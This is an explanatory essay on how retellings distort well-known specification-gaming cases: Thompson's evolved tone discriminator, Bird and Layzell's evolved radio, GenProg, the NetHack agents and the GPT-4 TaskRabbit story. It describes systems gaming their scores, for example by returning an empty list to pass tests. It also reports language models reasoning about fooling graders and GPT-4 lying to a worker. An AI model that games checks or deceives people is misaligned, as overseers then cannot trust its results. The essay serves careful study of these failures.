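# How retellings changed well-known cases of specification gaming

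## What specification gaming is and how a retelling can change a case

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without doing what the designers wanted. When the objective is a reward signal, a number that a learning program receives as it acts, researchers call the behaviour reward hacking. Engineers and computer scientists have seen specification gaming for decades, and lecturers, journalists and forum users often retell a few of their experiments as stories about badly stated goals. Several of those stories no longer match the experiments, because people have added details and motives and, in one case, combined two experiments into one.

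In an invented example, an engineer wants a simulated robot arm to move ten parcels from a table into a bin. The engineer places a light beam across the mouth of the bin and awards one point each time something breaks it. An arm that moves all ten parcels into the bin earns ten points, but one that dips a single parcel through the beam once a second for the whole sixty-second trial earns sixty and leaves the bin empty. The dipping arm scores higher because the engineer wanted the table cleared but awarded points for beam breaks.

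In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) trace such results to a mistake in how the task was specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. In their example, the designers of a block-stacking experiment wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without any stacking. This is a good result for someone who only wants to know how well an algorithm pursues a given objective, but a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks.

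The mistake can also lie outside the score. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate flawed rewards from environments that give the agent too much freedom, but acknowledge that the two overlap. The light beam is an example of a flawed reward. If a bug in the simulator let the arm push parcels through the wall of the bin, the reward might be sound, and the engineer would have to fix the simulator.

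### How a search comes to exploit a score

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly scores candidate designs with a formula called the fitness function, keeps the better ones and varies them at random. For the parcel arm, the search might start with a hundred controllers, each a list of random numbers that drives the joints. Most flail and score nothing. One knocks a parcel into the bin and scores one point. Another snags a parcel, jerks it in and out of the beam, and scores three. The program discards the low scorers, copies the others with small random changes, and runs the trial again. Some copies of the jerking controller jerk faster. After enough generations, nearly every controller moves a parcel in and out of the beam, although no step of the procedure used any information about bins, tables or the engineer's intent.

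In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who had seen their own searches do this. They note that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity, and that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler than achieving the outcome the measure stands for. One of their examples is GenProg, which uses evolution to repair faulty software. Researchers gave it a broken sorting routine and a set of tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests scored as correctly ordered.

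Reinforcement learning usually adjusts one agent over many attempts instead of breeding a population. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the learned rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Training changes the policy so that actions that lead to more total reward become more frequent. The untrained arm moves more or less at random until a parcel happens to cross the beam and the arm gets a point. Training then makes the movements that preceded the point more likely. If the arm happens to pull the parcel back out and lower it again, it gets a second point, and training makes that movement more likely too.

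Designers can tell the agent what they want only through the reward. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto accordingly advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Designers often cannot follow this advice, since an agent may reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 contest built on the dungeon game NetHack, in which almost no agent could hope to finish the game, so entrants commonly trained on the game's running score. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

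*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a 2022 paper by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, tries to state the mismatch exactly. Let J_P(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the proxy, the score the designers wrote down, and let J_T(π) be its expected total under the true reward, which measures what they wanted. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. In symbols, no two policies π and π′ can have both J_P(π′) > J_P(π) and J_T(π′) < J_T(π). The light beam fails this test because clearing the table gives 10 on both measures, while dipping gives 60 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

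Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, objected that a definition should also specify what makes a proxy reasonable and how bad a result must be to count as reward hacking. Laidlaw's definition relies on a reference policy, the kind of behaviour the designers had in mind when they wrote the score. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the reference policy does. If the engineer pictured a person steering the arm and dropping parcels in one by one, every beam break would mean one parcel delivered. That correlation holds until training leads the arm to do things that person would not do.

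Neither definition refers to what the agent believes or intends. An agent can exploit a reward without any model of its designers, so a story in which it outwits them needs further evidence.

### Real experiments and later accounts

Some cautionary tales about machine learning have no known experiment behind them. In the most famous, the army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learns to detect some other difference between the pictures. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992. In some, the network distinguishes cloudy days from sunny ones. In another, it distinguishes morning shadows from afternoon shadows, and in Marvin Minsky's version, it distinguishes two rolls of film that were developed differently. No one has found a report of the experiment, and the story's most likely origin is a speculative question that Edward Fredkin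 asked at a conference in the 1960s.

The cases that follow are real and involve two circuits evolved at the University of Sussex, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, an agent for the boat race game CoastRunners, a program that paused Tetris, and several simulated robots. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) is a full case study of the first circuit. The aim is to find out which details of each case agree with the original report, meaning the first account by the people who ran the experiment, with any later analysis they published. A retelling is any later account, whoever wrote it. An embellishment is a detail in a retelling that the original report contradicts or does not contain.

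Retellings can't be assumed to be accurate, even in print. Researchers have studied this closely in medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, found 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations and references against their sources. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled earlier studies and found errors in 25.4% of quotations and major errors in 11.9%. Indirect references, where a writer relies on an intermediate source, accounted for less than a sixth of the problems. These figures cover formal citations in journals, whereas stories of specification gaming have mostly spread by word of mouth, which Lehman and colleagues call "prone to error and outright loss".

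### Six kinds of change

Suppose the engineer with the parcel arm publishes a short report, explaining that the arm was simulated and that dipping appeared in three of twenty training runs. Retellers could alter this account in several ways, all of which have parallels in the real cases.

Conflation merges two separate experiments into one story. If the same laboratory had also trained a wheeled cart to push crates, a reteller might describe a cart that rolls crates back and forth through a light beam. This error is hard to notice because a reader who checks either half of the story will find a genuine source for it. Conflation has affected retellings of the two Sussex circuits the most.

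Some retellings inflate a detail, making a number, an object or a consequence bigger or more vivid than it was. For example, the sixty dips become thousands and the arm wears out its motor. The core of the story may still be true, which makes readers somewhat less likely to question the exaggeration.

A retelling can inflate certainty by removing a frequency, a condition or a doubt. For example, a writer might say that an arm trained this way always learns to dip, when it did so in three runs out of twenty. Omission alone can have this effect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives a recent example about GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. In the popular story, the model tried to hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story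 seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, or that the model could not browse the web and the researcher did so on its behalf.

A polished retelling may also look more reliable than a rough one. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes experiments in which language models passed texts along a chain of 100 rewritings. Human readers found the final versions more polished and credible than the originals, though the factual content had degraded. The experiments show that a text can seem more credible as it becomes less accurate, but they don't show how often this happens when people retell stories.

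Added intent gives a system a motive, plan or understanding without evidence in the original report, for example by saying that the arm realised the engineer was watching only the beam and decided to cheat. It is the most disputed of the six, because talk of goals is often useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of talking the intentional stance. In his example, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, supposing that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen is a more practical way to predict its next move than working through its circuitry. *Trilemma* (2026), a paper on how AI agents trade honesty against other aims, also defends such words because they help with prediction. It argues that an observer who infers a goal from the first half of an agent's run can forecast the second half far better, without making any claim about mental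 states. However, *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, warns that the choice of term can imply a claim about intent before anyone has tested that claim.

Different descriptions of the same behavior can imply different predictions. "The arm is trying to break the beam" predicts more dipping, which does occur. "The arm is trying to fool the engineer" also predicts that the arm would act differently if the engineer's knowledge changed and the score did not. That can't be tested from a report that records only movements and points. Summerfield and colleagues use a similar standard for deception: the system must mislead another agent with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. A lively verb in the original report doesn't settle the matter either. Lehman and colleagues write of evolution discovering a "cheat",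 but in the same paper they deny that evolution has foresight.

When a retelling adds a motive to an older case, newer systems make that motive sound more natural than it was. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) writes that simple early algorithms found their exploits "more or less by accident", whereas current language models sometimes reason in writing about how to fool a grader. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale. Such text may reflect only part of the process behind a model's output, but it is still evidence about intent. The older experiments produced no such text, though a reader used to newer models can easily imagine that they did.

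A retelling can also turn a simulation into a physical machine, so that the simulated arm becomes a warehouse robot that tricked its supervisors. This matters because simulators rarely copy physics exactly, and some exploits work only because of the errors. A real gripper might drop the parcel on the third dip. The new version also puts people in the room with the machine, which makes a story of deception easier to believe.

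Retellers overlook the weakness of evidence that comes from a single witness with a stake in the story. The engineer recalls in a talk that the arm once beat every rival at a trade fair, and later writers state the victory as fact, although no one else wrote anything down. Such a witness can be wrong without lying. Summerfield and colleagues describe attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, in which trainers who had raised the animals reported remarkable feats of signing. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, then documented every session with the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers were prompting the signs without knowing it. Some of the best stories about Eurisko also depend on its author's word.

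### Three verdicts

Comparing a retold detail with the original report can lead to one of three verdicts. A detail is contradicted if it and the original cannot both be true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives a clear example from outside the cases covered here. In 2017 Evgeniy Nikolaychuk wrote that a network meant to tell dogs from wolves had mistakenly learned to look for snow. Ribeiro and colleagues state in the 2016 paper behind the story that they trained the bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people could spot the fault.

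A detail is absent from the original if the report neither supports nor contradicts it. The parcel arm's worn-out motor would be an example if the engineer had not discussed wear. An absent detail may still be true, since authors leave things out and sometimes mention them years later in an interview, but the reteller needs another source for it.

The third verdict, unverifiable, applies when no accessible record could settle the point. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the prompts and transcript of the TaskRabbit test are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher hinted that GPT-4 should lie. GPT-4 may have thought of the lie unaided, but a retelling that states this as fact goes beyond the evidence.

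## Thompson's tone discriminator: the experiment and the later analysis

The first of the two Sussex circuits distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Adrian Thompson presented it at a conference in 1996, and the proceedings were published in 1997. He wanted the output to go to 5 volts as soon as one tone arrived and to 0 volts for the other. He chose the task as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing, though he noted that a similar circuit might decode binary data sent down a telephone line as two frequencies.

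Thompson tested every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. He used a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA contains many small logic cells, and software can rewire them by loading new settings into the chip's memory. The XC6216 has 64 rows of 64 cells, each connected to its four nearest neighbours. Each cell's function unit can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, or act as a multiplexer, a switch that uses one signal to choose between two others. A cell can also pass a signal straight across from one neighbour to another while its function unit does something else.

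The experiment used only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, with one fixed input and one fixed output. Configuring these hundred cells took 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell. No setting could damage the chip, so the search could try any string of bits.

The task would be easy with the usual parts. An engineer would count the ticks of a clock between one wave and the next, or use a resistor and capacitor that charge at a known rate. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, so the circuit had to measure intervals about five orders of magnitude longer than the response time of its parts. Thompson reports that many people thought this would be impossible.

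Thompson left out the clock on purpose. Human designers keep a circuit manageable by dividing it into parts they can understand separately and restricting how those parts affect each other. A clock is one such restriction, because it gives every component time to settle before the next step. Thompson argued that evolution doesn't need these restrictions when variations are selected by how the physical chip behaves. He meant the experiment to show what a search could find without them.

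### The search and its score

The search began with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits. The program loaded each one onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit, then bred the next fifty. It copied the best string unchanged and derived the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so the top circuit had on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. It combined two parents with probability 0.7 and made an average of 2.7 mutations in each new string.

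To score a circuit, the equipment played ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order and without gaps. During each burst an integrator, a device that adds up voltage over time, recorded a total for the output pin. Let i_t be the total for burst t, S₁ the set of five 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ the set of five 10 kHz bursts. The 1996 preprint of Thompson's paper gives the fitness function as

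fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i_t over S₁) − k₂ × (sum of i_t over S₁₀) |

where k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. The formula rewards a large gap between the average output for one tone and the average output for the other. A circuit whose output is always 5 volts scores almost nothing, because the two sums nearly cancel. The vertical bars mark an absolute value, so it makes no difference which tone produces the higher output.

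Thompson chose the two constants by experiment so that a circuit that merely connects its input to its output would score zero. Such a circuit can't tell the tones apart, since its output is high half the time for both, but the integrator gave slightly different totals for the two frequencies. With both constants set to 1, a straight connection therefore earned a small score, and Thompson found that the search got stuck on such circuits. The constants he chose differ by only about 0.7%. These circuits are the clearest example of specification gaming in the paper, because they gained their score from a quirk of the measuring equipment.

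Thompson had also tried a cruder score, which recorded only whether the output was a logical 0 or a logical 1. Those experiments failed, and he concluded that the score must give credit for very small improvements, as measuring the average voltage does.

Each test took five seconds, so a generation of fifty circuits took a little over four minutes and 5,000 generations took about two weeks. The program ran about 250,000 tests in that time, while the 1,800 bits have roughly 10^542 possible settings. Thompson says the process took two to three weeks in total and required no human time, since he was working on another project.

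### From a copied input to a steady output

Thompson kept an oscilloscope attached to the output pin and photographed the screen as the best circuit in the population changed.

| Generation | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Steady 5 volts | Steady 5 volts |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high part | Copy of the input, with the same ripple |
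| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Still mostly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 volts | Steady 5 volts |

No circuit in the first generation could do the task, and the best one scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 1,100 the output was almost perfectly steady for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 1,400 it no longer was. The newer circuits' outputs looked messier, but their averages differed between the two tones, and the fitness function measured that difference. By generation 2,800 the outputs for the two tones had swapped, which didn't lower the fitness score because the formula used the absolute value of the difference.

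According to Thompson, the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate consists of a few transistors that amplify their input very strongly, so its output usually goes fully high or fully low. Designers follow rules that let them treat these two extremes as 1 and 0. The search followed no such rules, and the gates also produced voltages in between. Thompson writes that evolution "does not 'know'" what the chip's designers intended, putting the verb in quotation marks.

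The output looked perfect in the photograph from generation 3,500, but occasional spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. The output did not visibly change over another thousand generations, and Thompson chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. When the tone changed, this circuit's output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no delay that he could see.

### Clamping and the count of 32 cells

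To find out which of the hundred cells mattered, Thompson first traced every wiring path that could lead to the output and removed everything else from the diagram, which left about half of the cells and wires. He then clamped cells to test which ones actually contributed to the behaviour.

Clamping a cell means fixing the output of its function unit at a constant 0 or 1. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and measured the circuit's fitness again, using longer tests than during evolution. If the fitness fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another, building up the largest set of cells it could clamp together without changing the circuit's behaviour.

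The tests missed some cells in the extreme top-left corner because clamping any one of them reduced fitness too little to detect, though clamping them all had a noticeable effect. For these cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. The final count therefore depends partly on what he could see on the screen.

Thompson concluded that the circuit used only 32 cells. His diagram of the functional part shades some cells grey. The wiring trace had removed these cells because they have no connected path to the output, but the circuit performed worse when he clamped them.

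Accounts differ on whether the 32 cells include the grey ones. Davidson (1997), in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, a *New Scientist* article that quotes Thompson, counts 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no route to the output, for a total of 37. Thompson's own paper suggests the total is 32. Its diagram leaves out only the cells that he could clamp harmlessly, so it includes the grey ones, and he gives the figure of 32 for the whole circuit just after discussing them. He never explicitly says that the count includes the grey cells, but it would be odd to write that the circuit used only 32 cells if there were 37 that he could not clamp.

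Nothing in the fitness function rewarded a small circuit. Thompson suggests that the small number of cells may be a side effect of the search, which under some conditions tends to favour circuits that most mutations don't harm. A circuit that uses fewer cells can be damaged by fewer mutations. He also thinks it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task, though he admits that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong. The paper doesn't compare the circuit with a hand-designed one.

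The grey cells differed greatly in importance. Clamping one in the top-left corner had only a small effect, either adding unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delaying its response to a change of tone. Clamping the function unit of the grey cell at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, although none of the cell's neighbours used that unit's output. Two active connections did pass through this cell, so it was not completely isolated from the working circuit.

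Thompson inferred that the grey cells influenced the circuit by some means other than the normal wires between cells, probably through a very local effect on the components next to them. He named the power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling as possible routes, but had not established whether either was responsible.

### How the circuit measures a tone

The circuit contains many feedback loops, paths by which a cell's output can return and affect its own input. Thompson told Davidson that these loops probably produced delayed versions of the input signal that interfered with the original, but said he didn't have "the faintest idea how it works". He then studied the circuit in detail with his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell. By 1999 they could explain most of it, and their results do not fit his earlier suggestion.

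They began by assuming, for the moment, that every cell behaved as an ordinary logic gate, which let them draw the circuit as a logic diagram in three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain feedback loops and many gates in which one input can make the others irrelevant. If one input of an AND gate is 0, for example, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. All the gates in these two parts settle at fixed values within 20 nanoseconds and stay there until the input goes low again.

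Part C is a loop built around a multiplexer, and it produces the whole circuit's output. While part B is static, the multiplexer selects its own output, fed back after a delay of about 9 nanoseconds and an even number of inversions. The inversions cancel out, so the signal returns at the same level, high or low. In its most stable condition, the loop holds its last value, like a one-bit memory.

The output changes only when the input falls from high to low. Thompson and Layzell tried single pulses in place of continuous tones, and the circuit responded correctly, although it had never been selected for this. One short pulse switched the output to high, and further short pulses left it there. A single long pulse switched it back to low. The length of the low gaps made no difference, and 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side of a pulse was enough. The output always reached its correct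 value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

The timing is hard to explain. Each pulse of a 1 kHz square wave lasts 500 microseconds, and each pulse of a 10 kHz wave lasts 50. Parts A and B freeze 20 nanoseconds into either pulse, so they are static for nearly all of even the shorter one. Every gate should therefore be in the same state at the end of both pulses, but within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output depends on how long it lasted. Some physical quantity must have kept changing while no gate was switching.

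Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe themselves, so they checked in several ways that the circuit really was inactive during a pulse:

- They measured its power consumption, which returned to the resting level.
- They routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time. The extra wiring sometimes disturbed the circuit or stopped it from working, but they managed to observe at least one signal from each feedback loop while the circuit was still telling the pulses apart, and saw no activity.
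- They built a detector out of two FPGA cells to catch pulses too short to show up at a pin. It found none in any of the loops.

They also tried to reproduce the behaviour outside the FPGA, by simulating the circuit with many different time delays and stray capacitances and by building a physical copy from separate multiplexer chips. Neither version could distinguish the tones, so the circuit must depend on a property of its FPGA implementation that the logic diagram leaves out.

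The saved history of the search supported the same conclusion. Thompson and Layzell went back to the first circuit that had responded to frequency. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency, even though the two circuits have the same logic diagram. The mutations between them changed details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored. In a conventional digital design, such a change would make no difference.

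The final circuit has similar oscillations in part A. When a pulse ends, the loops in A can oscillate again, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ with the length of the pulse. Parts B and C convert that difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion well and could reproduce it in simulation.

The later analysis also explained what the grey cells do. The conversion works only if signals from part A reach B and C with the right delays, and the grey cells all lie beside the paths of those signals or form part of them. When the researchers varied the delays in their simulation, the effect resembled that of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells therefore help tune the delays, and nothing in the analysis suggests that they measure the length of the pulse.

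Thompson and Layzell could not explain one step, which is how the pulse length sets the state from which part A begins to oscillate. They ruled out activity in the circuit, including circulating glitches and beats between frequencies. They also ruled out slow self-heating of the chip and metastability, in which a component hovers for a time between 0 and 1. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. In 1997 it was fair to say that nobody knew how the circuit worked. By 1999 that was true only of the physical effect behind the timing.

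The analysis also addressed the worry that a circuit with such unfamiliar dynamics might work for a long time and then suddenly misbehave. A five-second test would not reveal such a fault. Thompson and Layzell judged long-term faults of this kind highly unlikely, because every high half-cycle of the input forces the gates back into the same stable state.

### Other regions, chips and temperatures

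A circuit that depends on stray physical effects may stop working when it is moved. Thompson tested this in the original paper by loading the final population of fifty circuits into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old region lost about 7% of its fitness, but another came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there. After 100 more generations, the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, its best circuit again lost fitness and another one behaved perfectly.

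The fifty circuits were closely related because the population had converged genetically before its fitness began to rise, but they still varied enough to supply a circuit that worked in the new region almost at once. The 7% figure is easy to misread because it applies to only one configuration, while the population as a whole adapted quickly.

The test also used only one chip. Thompson and Layzell later stated that the circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same model, but they did not say how much worse or imply that it stopped working.

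During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C. At 31.2°C, the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for frequencies above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below about 1.6 kHz. In between, the output pulsed from one level to the other. Both test tones were well outside this middle range. Thompson reports that the circuit worked perfectly over the whole 10-degree range in which it had evolved.

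Thompson heated the chip with a nearby 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone rose to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. Heat raises the frequencies at which the output switches, and cold lowers them. This happens because the circuit's only time reference is the electrical properties of its components, which change with temperature. Ordinary digital circuits, by contrast, tend to behave identically over a wide temperature range and then fail abruptly.

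This sensitivity makes the tone discriminator an awkward example of specification gaming. The final circuit did what Thompson wanted, and he had deliberately left the search free to use any physical property of the chip. The fitness function did not test circuits on other chips or over a wider temperature range, so the search did not select for circuits that could tolerate those changes. Thompson wrote that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

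As a remedy, he planned to score each circuit on about ten FPGAs from separate batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages. The chips could work in parallel, so evolution would take no longer. He pursued the problem of tolerance in a later paper, *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998). *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes the equipment, which Thompson called the Evolvatron, as a controlled environment that exposed circuits to a range of conditions while they evolved.

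Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) described a strategy for evolving tolerant circuits in *Explorations in design space*. They judged that useful but radically unconventional designs were "in sight", which implies that they did not yet have one. Thompson and Layzell (2000) returned to the subject in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*.

Work on such circuits then nearly stopped because, according to Whitley and colleagues, Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series and manufacturers of later FPGAs did not publish what each configuration bit controlled. Research resumed after engineers worked out the format of another chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four of these supposedly identical chips and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%.

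They also evolved an oscillator to produce pulses at a chosen frequency and copied the best one to three other chips. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts, but the circuit worked normally again after the chip cooled. The copies did much worse than Thompson's circuit, which lost 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip. But Thompson didn't test his circuit on a different chip, and the two experiments used different circuits, tasks and chips, so we can't tell from this comparison how the tone discriminator would have performed.

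Whitley and colleagues were still trying to evolve a tone discriminator when they wrote their paper. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports successfully replicating Thompson's experiment on an iCE40, using a set-up that could reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often as previous approaches. Thompson's result therefore did not depend on one unusual chip, or even on one model of chip, although the new circuit may measure the tones differently.

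## The evolved radio: what Bird and Layzell reported

Paul Layzell, who helped Thompson analyse the tone discriminator, ran the second Sussex experiment on equipment of his own design. He tried to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate a steadily repeating signal, and half of his runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating, because they amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Bird and Layzell reported both outcomes in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002).

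### A board of switches instead of an FPGA

Layzell's equipment, which he called the evolvable motherboard, contains no FPGA. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, explains that the maker of an FPGA has already chosen its basic components and how they can connect. An experimenter also can't reach most points inside the chip with a probe, which makes an evolved circuit very hard to analyse. Layzell wanted to choose the components himself and measure the voltage anywhere in the circuit.

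The motherboard is a triangular grid of wires with about 1,500 analogue switches where the wires cross. An analogue switch lets through whatever voltage arrives, not just a 0 or a 1. Up to six smaller boards plug into the grid and hold the components, which can be anything from single transistors to complete integrated circuits. A computer opens and closes the switches, and each pattern wires the components together differently. Layzell put the number of possible circuits at 10^420. Setting up a new one takes less than a millisecond.

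The switches are semiconductor devices too. A closed switch behaves roughly like a 50-ohm resistor, but it also has a little capacitance and inductance, so it stores small amounts of energy in electric and magnetic fields. A search could therefore use the switches as circuit components as well as connections.

### The target and the score

The target frequency was 25 kHz, or one cycle every 40 microseconds. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a resistor and a capacitor. The capacitor stores charge, the resistor controls how quickly it drains, and the time this takes depends on the product of their values. For example, a 10,000-ohm resistor and a 4-nanofarad capacitor give a product of 40 microseconds. Lower frequencies need larger products, and large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip. Layzell wanted to find out whether evolution could reach a precise frequency without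 capacitors, so he supplied only ten bipolar transistors, devices in which a small current controls a larger one.

He began with a score that rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation. This failed because random circuits almost never oscillate, and if no circuit in the population oscillates, the score can't rank one above another. Logic gates connected in a loop often oscillate, but a network of transistors does so only when its voltages and currents have precise values.

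Layzell therefore decided to reward the amplitude of the output, the size of its voltage swing, even if the output was only noise. Every circuit produces some noise, so the program could now favour those that produced more of it. Bird and Layzell give the full fitness function as

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

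The equipment took 20 readings of each circuit's output, 100 microseconds apart, so it sampled the output for about 2 milliseconds. The terms of the formula are:

- a, the average amplitude over the 20 readings
- f, the average frequency over the same readings
- f_min and f_max, the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies
- f_target, the target of 25 kHz
- k, a constant that converts frequency into volts. Layzell set the equipment so that 25 kHz corresponded to 3 volts, which makes k equal to 0.12 volts per kilohertz.

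The last bracket is largest when the average frequency is exactly 25 kHz and shrinks by one for every kilohertz the average is above or below that. The ratio f_min / f_max rewards steadiness, because it equals 1 if all 20 readings agree and falls towards 0 as they spread out.

Two features of the set-up were meant to exclude false oscillations. One was the 60 Hz limit, which kept the frequency reward from going to mains hum, the signal that wiring picks up from Britain's 50 Hz electricity supply. Layzell had thus anticipated one kind of outside signal, but the formula gave full credit to any other above the limit.

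The second precaution was a device that converted the output's frequency into a voltage before the computer sampled it. This prevented aliasing, an error in which a fast wave looks like a slow one because the samples are too far apart. For instance, a computer that takes 100,000 samples a second gets the same readings from a 125 kHz wave as from a 25 kHz one. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits evolved on FPGAs that met their goal through aliasing, by oscillating at a multiple of the target frequency. However, Layzell's converter measured the frequency of whatever signal reached the output and could not detect where it came from.

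### How an amplifier gets a high score

The table applies the formula to five invented circuits, with amplitude in volts. The converter only worked with signals above 10 millivolts, so the first circuit scores nothing for frequency.

| Circuit | Amplitude | Frequency readings | Average frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 5 mV | None | None | 0.005 |
| Amplified noise | 40 mV | 5 to 45 kHz | 25 kHz | 0.37 |
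| True oscillator, off target | 100 mV | Steady | 10 kHz | 1.30 |
| Amplifier of a steady outside signal | 30 mV | 23.5 to 24.5 kHz | 24 kHz | 2.79 |
| True oscillator, on target | 100 mV | Steady | 25 kHz | 3.10 |

For the amplifier of an outside signal, the bracket is 25 − 1 = 24 kHz. Scaling this by k gives 2.88 volts. The ratio of the lowest frequency to the highest is 23.5 / 24.5, or about 0.96, which reduces 2.88 to 2.76. Adding the amplitude of 0.03 gives a score of 2.79. This circuit generates no signal of its own, but it gets 90% of the score of an oscillator that is exactly on target and more than twice the score of one running steadily at 10 kHz.

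The result depends on the length of the test. Two milliseconds covers about 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and a signal can hold steady for that long even if it soon wanders. Suppose the equipment had sampled the same amplifier for a full second while the outside signal drifted between 10 and 40 kHz. The average might still be 25 kHz, but the ratio would be only 0.25 and the score would fall to 0.78. A one-second sample would also have made each test more than a hundred times as long, because Layzell's equipment needed 5 milliseconds to settle and 2 to sample.

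The reward for amplitude contributes only 0.03 of the amplifier's final score of 2.79, but it mattered earlier in the search. While no circuit oscillated, the program kept the circuits with the largest output, which favoured amplifiers. Once the population contained strong amplifiers, one that happened to pick up a steady signal could receive the much larger reward for frequency.

### Ten oscillators and some radios

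Layzell ran the search 20 times. Ten runs produced circuits that oscillated within 1% of the 25 kHz target, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on physical hardware to reach their target frequencies. A retelling in which the experiment failed to produce an oscillator, or produced a radio instead, contradicts the paper.

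These ten successes were hard to explain. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Layzell simulated a circuit with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real one, but the simulated circuit did not oscillate. He suspected that the switches played an important part. He had designed the motherboard to make measurement easy, but he could probe only the connections to each switch, not the circuitry inside it.

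Other circuits scored highly but showed no stable oscillation on an oscilloscope. Their signals had amplitudes of about 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that some of these circuits had amplified radio signals that were stable enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. They identified nearby PCs as the source of the signals.

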